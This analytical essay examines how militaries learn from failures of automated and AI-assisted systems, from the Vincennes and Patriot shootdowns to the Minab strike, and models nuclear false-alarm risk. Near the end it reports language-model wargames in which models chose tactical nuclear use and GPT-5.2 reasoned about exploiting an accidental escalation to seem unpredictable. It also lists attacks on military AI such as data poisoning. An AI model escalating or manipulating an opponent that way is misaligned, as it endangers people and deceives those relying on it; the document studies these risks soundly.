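Two governments can't agree to limit a danger that neither has noticed, but armed forces have often noticed a danger years before they did much about it. The Aegis air-defence system and the Patriot missile battery had no machine learning, but much like newer military software, they turned sensor data into a picture of the threat for people who had little time to question it. Crews using each system killed people they did not intend to harm, and the official findings are at least partly public.

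### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the U.S. cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes.

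Warships send aircraft a radio query, and the aircraft reply with a code. Some codes belong only to military aircraft. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that sent the queries didn't automatically follow the plane. For almost 90 seconds the device kept listening to the area around the airfield, where it probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use that code, so he announced that the aircraft he had selected was an F-14.

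A second sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain had the same information in front of him but didn't look at it. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that couldn't show altitude. When the first missile hit, the airliner was at about 13,500 feet. Navy medical experts suggested that the sailor had unconsciously changed what he saw to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

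The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. The system had recorded a civilian code and a steady climb, which suggested an airliner but didn't prove it was one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis couldn't tell one type of aircraft from another. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they write that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian.

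An earlier disaster had made this one more likely. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired a shot. Revised rules then made clear that captains in the Gulf need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. The Navy had learned its lesson by the usual test, a lasting change in conduct, yet the inquiry lists the attack on the Stark among the captain's reasons for firing at the airliner.

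The investigators finished in 25 days. They recommended showing altitude on the large screen, making the query device follow the selected aircraft, and holding exercises in which some target drones imitate airliners. They recommended no changes to the rules on when to fire and no punishments. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, also promised psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Congressional auditors complained that stress had also been missing from the Navy's operational tests, in a report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*.

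Designing displays that helped people under stress took much longer. The Navy made repairs and started a research programme on the problem after the two disasters. Eight years after the shootdown, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996) that the existing equipment still didn't serve experienced officers well. Meanwhile the Navy put Aegis on dozens more ships, because it had little reason to hold back a system whose data had been right.

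### Patriot, 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, which the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly pilots fly. Patriot guards lower and far busier airspace, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance was to leave the automatic mode off.

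The Army turned on Patriot's automation in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each engagement. There were stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none. The Army was delighted with the system and afterwards reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that operators would trust the automation too much, but the warning had no effect.

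On 22 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a long chain of causes:

- Patriot's computer took the descending aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, because its criteria covered every such missile in the world and not just the ones Iraq had.
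- The Tornado's identification device had a fault, probably a loss of power, that set off no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second kind of identification, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.
- The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system.

If they had waited, the aircraft would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

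After the Tornado was lost, commanders quickly put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. Eleven days after the loss, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. The officer either didn't know or forgot that, with the batteries in automatic mode, this order would let the launchers fire. One fired at once, and its missile hit an American F/A-18 flying where the ballistic missile should have been, killing the pilot.

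Almost immediately after the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this more or less took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile leaves too little time to ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm at the time, and a similar one was still in force in 2017. This is the clearest case of restraint among recent automated systems. It probably helped that the dead were coalition airmen and that the Air Force could overrule the Army, whereas nobody with that kind of power was acting for the passengers on the Iranian airliner.

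Patriot performed very well against missiles. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Although that rate seems low, there were so few real targets that friendly aircraft accounted for two of Patriot's 11 engagements. By the rule of three, the Army would have needed about 60,000 sorties without a mistake to show that the rate was below 1 in 20,000.

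No peacetime test could have supplied that many, but the Army had other warnings. The main system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it, and was still urging the Pentagon to find the cause as well as fix the system.

The training problem lasted longest. In a 2003 briefing, the Army conceded that Patriot operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003). By December 2004 the Army was reporting changes to hardware, software and tactics. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong and teaching crews to question it. But in 2017 the courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs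 before they became proficient, and tests of new software still turned up the same kinds of mistakes.

The learning lag, counted from the first use of the automatic mode in combat, was 12 years for the lesson about authority to fire and at least 26 years for the lesson about training. One weapon can therefore have several lags, because its users may learn one lesson and not another.

### Target lists in Gaza

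Israel's use of AI in Gaza is much harder to judge, because there has been no public inquiry like the one into the Vincennes. Arab News lists four systems that Israeli forces have reportedly used: Habsora ("the Gospel"), Lavender, Fire Factory and Where's Daddy. They propose targets by searching surveillance, communications and other records, and they recommend munitions and strike times. Analysts who had produced about 50 targets a year reportedly began producing as many as 100 a day. Israel has publicly acknowledged using AI to help find targets.

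In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews in which six unnamed intelligence officers made serious allegations about how people used Lavender's lists. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one, and that the army had checked a sample and found that roughly one in ten had been marked wrongly. The army denied this, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. Nobody outside the army has had the access needed to determine which account is correct.

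If the officers are right, the army measured the error rate and decided it was acceptable, so the problem wasn't misplaced trust in a machine. At that rate, some 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked if it held for the whole list. Better logs or more testing would not have changed the army's conduct, because it already had the information. If the army is right, the important number is how many wrong proposals its analysts caught, which it hasn't published.

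Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that people remain responsible for mistakes made with AI but may stop feeling responsible, which could make them more willing to use force. That is plausible, but the evidence from Gaza is not enough to distinguish this effect from those of permissive orders or anger after the attack of 7 October 2023. There is no public sign that Israel has given up any of the four systems.

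### Drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so engineers have written software to guide drones through the last part of the flight. The pilot chooses a target on the video feed, and the software tracks its image and steers the drone to it even if the link fails. Because a person selects the target, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon. But a drone with a camera and processor good enough for this would need only a software update to look for targets of its own.

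So far, automatic targeting software has had trouble finding targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that it catches fewer than half of them because the enemy camouflages them. The article compares this with Pentagon data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Matviyuk's company has repeatedly had to decide how much to leave to the software. AI has been more useful for sorting through video. A former deputy defence minister told the BBC that it analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month.

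Ukrainian developers probably learn faster than the US Army did with Patriot. If a drone flies past a tank, the drone's crew knows within minutes and can complain to the manufacturer. But this feedback only catches misses. If a drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and hits it, the strike may go into the records as a success. Quick feedback therefore makes drones better at hitting targets, but not necessarily at identifying them.

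Reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone has killed civilians are also hard to confirm. Wreckage can show that a drone had the hardware to choose a target, but it usually can't show whether a pilot chose the target it hit. In 2021, a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. Many news outlets called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon, although the panel hadn't established that the drones chose their own targets or that they had killed anyone.

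### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian and UN officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times. A UN fact-finding mission later put the total at 157. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall built some time between 2013 and 2016 separated the two, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

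The United States was using Maven, which had grown from the 2017 project into a targeting system that Palantir built. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals to recommend targets and weapons. It also included Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that they used AI to process data but said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

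The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of what is known about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account that old intelligence and images were among the causes. The order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut its staff for protecting civilians. Some personnel had also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

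According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, almost seven years before the strike, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The information never reached anyone who could use it.

No published evidence shows that software decided by itself to attack the school. But Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article described AI's role as still unresolved on 23 October. Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame.

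If the September account is right, that distinction doesn't explain much. Staff left a check to the software, and the software's maker didn't consider the check its job, so nobody did it. This would be the kind of automation bias that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in their experiment. An officer who approves a target after such a failure has made the final decision, as Cooper promised, without knowing what the building is.

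Outdated data can also cause deadly mistakes without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and the databases used to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at an earlier address.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school in Minab was a war crime, though its finding isn't binding. The only change reported so far is technical. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir had built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies. The tools may well prevent another such strike, but officers could also come to believe that they have even less to check.

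### Rules in Washington

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised defences that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden attacks are exempt from this review.

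The directive would therefore have done little about any of the American failures described here. It exempts defences like Aegis and Patriot from review, for the most part, and Maven isn't an autonomous weapon because it only recommends targets to people. The directive's wording is also loose. Air defences had worked for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", and Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined it. In practice, officials accepted a "warm body" at the console as enough to meet it.

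In its January 2026 AI memorandum, which set the 30-day target for deploying new models, the Pentagon judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend). It also told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts with AI companies.

That clause led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company already supplied Claude for classified work but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon time to phase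 them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and courts disagreed about whether to suspend the government's measures while the cases continued.

The Pentagon's position had merit, because a commander needs to know before a war what a system will do, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But when Anthropic refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, it was also showing restraint based on testing and analysis, before any disaster with its own product. The government responded by trying to punish the company, which will not encourage other suppliers to report doubts about their models.

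Claude was still in Maven when the war with Iran began the next day. Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented what happened at Minab, because they allowed Claude to rank targets for a person to approve. Both sides had argued about autonomous weapons while armed forces were already relying on AI for advice.

### How secrecy slows an inquiry

In his first public account of the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe said the aircraft was diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry found it was climbing, inside the corridor, and flying slower than Crowe had said. Four crew members believed they had seen it descend. One gave a figure of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when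 it was falling into the sea. Without the data tapes, investigators would have had little reason to doubt the crew members.

The public could read much of this within seven weeks in a censored version of the report, but Crowe didn't acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

Later inquiries have been slower to publish or more secret. Britain published its summary on the Tornado after 14 months. The Ministry of Defence said its investigators could not have formed such an accurate picture without the US Army's help, which only an ally can expect. The Defense Science Board's summary on Patriot came out after 22 months, and the full report was classified. Nearly eight months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had published nothing about what caused it.

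Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew exactly which flight paths Patriot treats as hostile could design a missile to avoid them. Armed forces can also learn in private, though outsiders can't easily distinguish this from learning nothing. But secrecy keeps the lesson from others who need it. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, and unless the United States shares the findings on Minab, allied officers may also expect the software to catch outdated intelligence.

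Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to learning when even investigators with full access can find little evidence of how a decision was made. Kreps proposes that every AI recommendation carry a record of the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence. Investigators could then reconstruct a decision much as they did with the tapes from the Vincennes. These records would help the armed forces learn even if they stayed classified.

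### Are armed forces learning normally?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that armed forces want their systems to work, and that a system with large safety flaws doesn't work well. He adds that the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. On this view, military AI should follow the ordinary course of a new technology, with early overconfidence giving way to realistic expectations, as it partly did with Patriot.

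| Case | Official account of causes | Main changes known | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Public after 7 weeks | Display and training changes proposed; research | Wider |
| Patriot | Partly public after 14 months | Authority to fire, software, some training | Restricted |
| Gaza | None public | None known | Continued |
| Drones in Ukraine | None public | Frequent software updates | Wider |
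| Minab | None public by late October 2026 | New checking software, reportedly | No reported cut |

The table partly supports Horowitz. Armed forces changed something in most of these cases, and wider use isn't a failure to learn if the system has improved. But his argument depends on what "work" means. In 2003 Patriot was very good at stopping missiles, the measure the Army cared about most, and that success helped to hide the danger to aircraft. His point about validation has also weakened since the Pentagon cut its testing office and began pushing for faster deployment.

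A stronger version of the optimistic argument is that AI could prevent human mistakes. A simple program comparing spoken reports with radar data would have flagged the sailor's false report that the Iranian airliner was descending. Software could have compared the old record of the Minab site with recent pictures of a playground. People bombed the embassy in Belgrade without AI, and such mistakes will continue if armies refuse every tool that might catch them.

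But the number of mistakes also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose analysts choose 50 targets a year and get one wrong. If software makes them ten times as accurate but they now choose 100 targets a day, they make 73 mistakes a year. The number of targets has grown by a factor of 730, so the error rate would have to fall by the same factor to keep the number of mistakes constant. An army could argue, perhaps correctly, that precise strikes replace heavier bombing or shorten the war, but to show this it would have to publish how many targets it attacked, how many were mistakes and what it would have done without the software.

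## How learning lags affect deterrence and crises

Mistakes with military software have killed people but have not yet started a war between nuclear powers. In a crisis between two such powers, a government could start such a war by trusting its warning system more than the system's record justifies.

### Striking first on a false alarm

Suppose a government expects to lose 60 units in a war if it strikes first and 100 if its rival does. Striking makes the loss of 60 certain, while waiting carries an expected loss of 100 times the probability that the rival attacks. The government therefore does better by striking once it puts that probability above 60 per cent. More generally, the threshold is F/S, where F is the loss from striking first and S is the loss if the rival strikes first.

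Before any warning, the government puts the chance of an attack in this crisis at 1 per cent. Its AI warning system raises the alarm in 95 per cent of crises in which an attack is coming and in 2 per cent of those in which none is. In 10,000 such crises, the system would detect 95 of the 100 attacks and raise 198 false alarms in the other 9,900 crises. Only 95 of the 293 alarms would be real, so after an alarm the government should put the chance of an attack at 32 per cent and wait.

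If the operators instead think the false-alarm rate is 0.2 per cent, they expect about 20 false alarms rather than 198, and believe that 95 of 115 alarms, or 83 per cent, are real. Their untested confidence pushes the estimate over the threshold and the government strikes, even though the rival has done nothing different and the system is no worse.

| False-alarm rate the operators assume | Belief that an attack is coming | Choice |
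|---|---|---|
| 2% (the true rate) | 32% | Wait |
| 1% | 49% | Wait |
| 0.5% | 66% | Strike |
| 0.2% | 83% | Strike |

A government that struck on every alarm would start 198 needless wars in those 10,000 crises. Its losses would total about 18,100, including 100 for each of the five attacks the system missed. If it never struck first, its losses would total 10,000. But the operators would expect striking on every alarm to lead to losses of only about 7,400, so the policy would look sensible to them.

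Careful people could arrive at the figure of 0.2 per cent. It might be the true rate in peacetime, when operators gain nearly all their experience. They might also be relying on a short record, since a system with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate has a 55 per cent chance of producing no false alarms in 30 crises.

Knowing the true rate wouldn't prevent every needless strike. If the government already thinks an attack is 5 per cent likely, an alarm raises that probability to 71 per cent even at the true rate, and the government would still strike. With these numbers, the operators' mistake changes the decision only when the government's estimate before the alarm is between about 0.3 and 3 per cent.

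Keeping humans in charge doesn't remove the danger either, because humans make every decision in this example. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Those promises still allow AI in the systems that inform those humans. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information.

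### Less time to check an alarm

Suppose the government has a second warning system that is just as accurate and shares no faults with the first. If the second system detects nothing, the justified belief in an attack falls from 32 per cent to about 2 per cent. Even if operators believe both false-alarm rates are 0.2 per cent, their belief in an attack would fall from 83 to 19 per cent, and they would wait. If they have time to check the second system, it can therefore keep them from acting on a first alarm even when they underestimate the false-alarm rates by a factor of ten.

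Governments may have less time in future to verify an attack and choose a response. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts the traditional window at 15 to 30 minutes. It argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, cut this to less than ten. That probably overstates the lost time, because infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the glider. The defender mainly loses knowledge of where the weapon is going.

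The commentary's claims about how people behave under pressure are better supported. Hurried leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to drop them.

A fast conventional war could create similar pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how a government that fears losing before it can make a reasoned decision might adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack rather than after it lands. The government might also authorise local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

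AI could also give leaders more time. If software recognised a launch a few minutes sooner, they could use those minutes to recheck the warning. They might also want to scrutinise the software itself. At a workshop described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), experts working through a crisis over Taiwan could use a hypothetical AI assistant that would suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences. They immediately wanted to know more about how it worked so they could interpret its advice.

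This reaction is healthy but slow, and leaders may skip it if a missile is ten minutes away. Tong Zhao, a security scholar at Princeton, thinks very short timelines would give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI, as Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*.

### Accidents that look like attacks

When a software fault makes an uncrewed boat fire on a patrol ship, the ship's government has to decide whether somebody ordered the attack. If it knew that such boats often malfunctioned, it might accept an apology. But while the boats are new, neither side knows how often they malfunction, and the boat's owner would have reason to blame a fault even if it had ordered the attack.

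Horowitz points out that it is hard to convince a rival that an incident involving software was an accident. After two ships collide, both crews can at least describe what they saw. But the best evidence of a software fault is in code and logs that the owner will want to keep secret, and an outsider can't see how much autonomy a boat had.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists many ways an enemy could attack military AI, including stealing a model, poisoning its training data, blinding its sensors, cutting its data links and damaging the data centres it runs on. Complex systems also fail on their own, so the people using them may struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. A government that guesses wrong may retaliate for an attack that never happened, or keep relying on a system that an enemy has compromised.

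In the warning example, an intruder could cause a needless strike without access to any missiles. Suppose the operators had correctly measured a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, and the intruder then raised it to 2 per cent. The operators would still believe that 83 per cent of alarms were real, when only 32 per cent were. The rival has little reason to do this deliberately, since it would be the target of the strike, but it might do so by mistake while trying to blind the system. A third country might also do it on purpose.

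Researchers have paid more attention to what happens when military AI works than to what happens when it is disrupted. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, notes that there is little research on how disrupting these systems could threaten strategic stability, and that proposals for governing military AI rarely address this risk.

### Systems that have never met

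Two programs can each pass their tests and still escalate when they face each other. Suppose two navies plan patrols with software that recommends sending 20 per cent more ships than the rival has in the area. In testing, the simulated rival always sends ten ships, so each program recommends 12 and never more. When the two programs face each other, ten ships lead to 12, 12 lead to about 14, and after ten responses one navy is sending 62. An admiral would notice long before then, but people might not notice in time if the programs were directing drones or cyber defences that respond within seconds.

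The AI Frontiers commentary argues that no country will reveal its true AI capabilities in advance, so opposing systems will probably first meet in a live confrontation. This is a little too strong, because rival ships and aircraft already meet in peacetime, and their crews can learn something from how the other side's machines behave. But each military has reason to keep its best software switched off during these encounters.

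Warning systems can also affect each other without being connected. Suppose a second government knows that its own false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, and that its rival has an equally accurate system and will strike on any alarm. The chance of a deliberate attack is still 1 per cent, but the rival now has a further 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. An alarm then justifies a 59 per cent belief that an attack is under way, just below the threshold. The rival's overconfidence has brought the second government close to striking first, even though that government understands its own system perfectly.

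### Capabilities that nobody can measure

A weapon deters only if the rival knows about it. But showing a rival how well a targeting program works may help the rival defeat it. Governments therefore keep much of their software secret, so both sides may expect to win.

They may also both overestimate how much striking first would help. Railways and fast-firing guns favoured the defender in the First World War, but many officers had believed beforehand that they favoured the attacker. According to AI Frontiers, a similar belief about AI exists today. In the warning example, a government that wrongly thought AI had halved its loss from striking first, from 60 to 30, would strike whenever it believed an attack was more than 30 per cent likely. It would then strike on an alarm even if it knew the true false-alarm rate.

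Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that the speed and autonomy of military AI can make a threat more credible but can also undermine reassurance. A threat works best when the rival believes that backing down will keep it safe. If a machine might carry out the threat anyway, or act too fast for anyone to call it off, the rival has less reason to back down.

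The Soviet Perimeter system is an early example, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to retaliate. This would make it harder for an attacker to escape retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership, but it would also make a mistaken launch harder to stop.

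Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In earlier survey experiments, they found that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Surveys can measure whether people believe a hypothetical threat, but they are much worse at predicting how a frightened leader would respond to a machine that might fire by itself.

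Uncertainty can also make governments more careful. Edward Geist, whose work Lonergan discusses, expects AI to be so useful for deception that it acts as a "fog of war machine". If so, no government could be confident of finding all its rival's nuclear weapons, and deterrence would hold.

The warning example supports a version of this. Suppose the operators think the false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2 per cent. The average is 1.1 per cent, so after an alarm they put the chance that it is real at 47 per cent, and they wait. They can avoid the mistake without knowing the true rate, as long as they take their uncertainty about it into account.

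But operators who don't feel uncertain are in the greatest danger, as in Horowitz's automation bias period. And uncertainty about the rival's intentions makes a strike more likely. If it raises the government's initial estimate of the probability of an attack from 1 to 5 per cent, a single alarm is enough to trigger a strike.

### Secure forces and cautious governments

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on nuclear risk will depend mainly on second-strike capability. The more confident a government is that its weapons would survive an attack, the less reason it has to use AI in dangerous ways to gain speed.

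Secure forces also make a mistaken strike less likely in the warning example. Striking first hardly helps if the rival's weapons would survive and could be used to retaliate. Suppose the loss from striking first is 95 instead of 60. The threshold rises to 95 per cent, and operators who think 83 per cent of alarms are real now wait. To cross the new threshold, they would have to think the false-alarm rate was about 0.05 per cent, one-fortieth of the true rate. Secure forces therefore protect a government from quite large mistakes about its own software.

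Horowitz offers suggestive cases. The American general in charge of nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted people on board the new B-21. Russia, which relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's, has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation, since they may doubt that their weapons would survive. Dictators have a further motive to automate, because software can't refuse an order out of hidden opposition to the regime.

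These cases are too few to establish the argument, and Horowitz says it still needs testing. Perimeter is hard for the argument to explain, because the Soviet Union worked on this partly automatic retaliation system even though its missile submarines and enormous arsenal should have made it confident. Horowitz could reply that Soviet leaders weren't confident because they doubted they would live long enough to give the order. But researchers need to measure a government's confidence separately from what it builds, or the theory will fit every case.

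China may be another difficulty for the theory. It has far fewer warheads than the United States, so the theory suggests it should be more interested in automation. According to AI Frontiers, a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. This is modest evidence, though, because a government is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects.

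AI could also make secure forces more vulnerable by helping rivals find them. Suppose a country has 50 mobile missile launchers, and its rival has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of destroying all 50. If the chance for each launcher is only 90 per cent, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 0.5 per cent. A government that overestimates its tracking software by nine percentage points could therefore believe that an attack would probably succeed when it would almost certainly fail.

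Horowitz doubts that AI alone will make such attacks possible. A launcher can move while the attacker sends its location to a weapon and the weapon flies there. Small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow a submarine for long. These are good reasons to doubt that such attacks will be possible in the near future. But the country that owns the launchers can't inspect its rival's software, and may put its forces on a more dangerous alert because it fears what the software might be able to do.

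Secure nuclear forces also do less to prevent smaller wars. In what strategists call the stability–instability paradox, two countries that don't expect each other to start a nuclear war feel freer to fight a limited one. Armed forces use most of their AI in conventional operations, so a government could be very careful with its warning system and still take considerable risks with its drones.

### Language models playing leaders

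Researchers can't experiment with real nuclear crises, so they have used language models to simulate them. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither player could see the other's choice in advance. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

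Players used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning strikes on the battlefield rather than on the enemy's homeland, in 95 per cent of games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, but after only 18 per cent of those that amounted to tactical use or worse.

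Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of the games. This fits the worry about compressed time only loosely, because the deadline was a final turn after which a losing player had lost for good, not a limit on time to think. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

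The simulation also included accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. The player learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. Jacobs presents this figure as a sign that the models went beyond what their own reasoning supported, but the simulation imposed the accidents on them. Accidents also caused two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

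After one of these accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now see it as willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could use this impression. A government might likewise find it useful to let a rival believe, at least for a few hours, that a malfunction was deliberate. A hotline wouldn't help much if the government whose system malfunctioned preferred not to explain what happened.

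The rules of the game make the headline figures much less alarming. The player that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a player with enough territory won. Using nuclear weapons also gained territory against conventional forces, so a model that used them was often just playing well. The sample was small, and newer models have since replaced all three models in the study. A commentary in War on the Rocks praised Payne's caveats but warned against treating the study as proof that AI in military systems will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation.

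In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players fight out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed nations. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in such games. Payne considers the practical risk limited. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that these models already advise human strategists.

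Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to choose an action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The models advised real countries and had no territory to win. Each answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 responses in all. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

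These results are less contradictory than they look. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The scoring, the deadlines and the players' responses to each other could account for much of the remaining difference.

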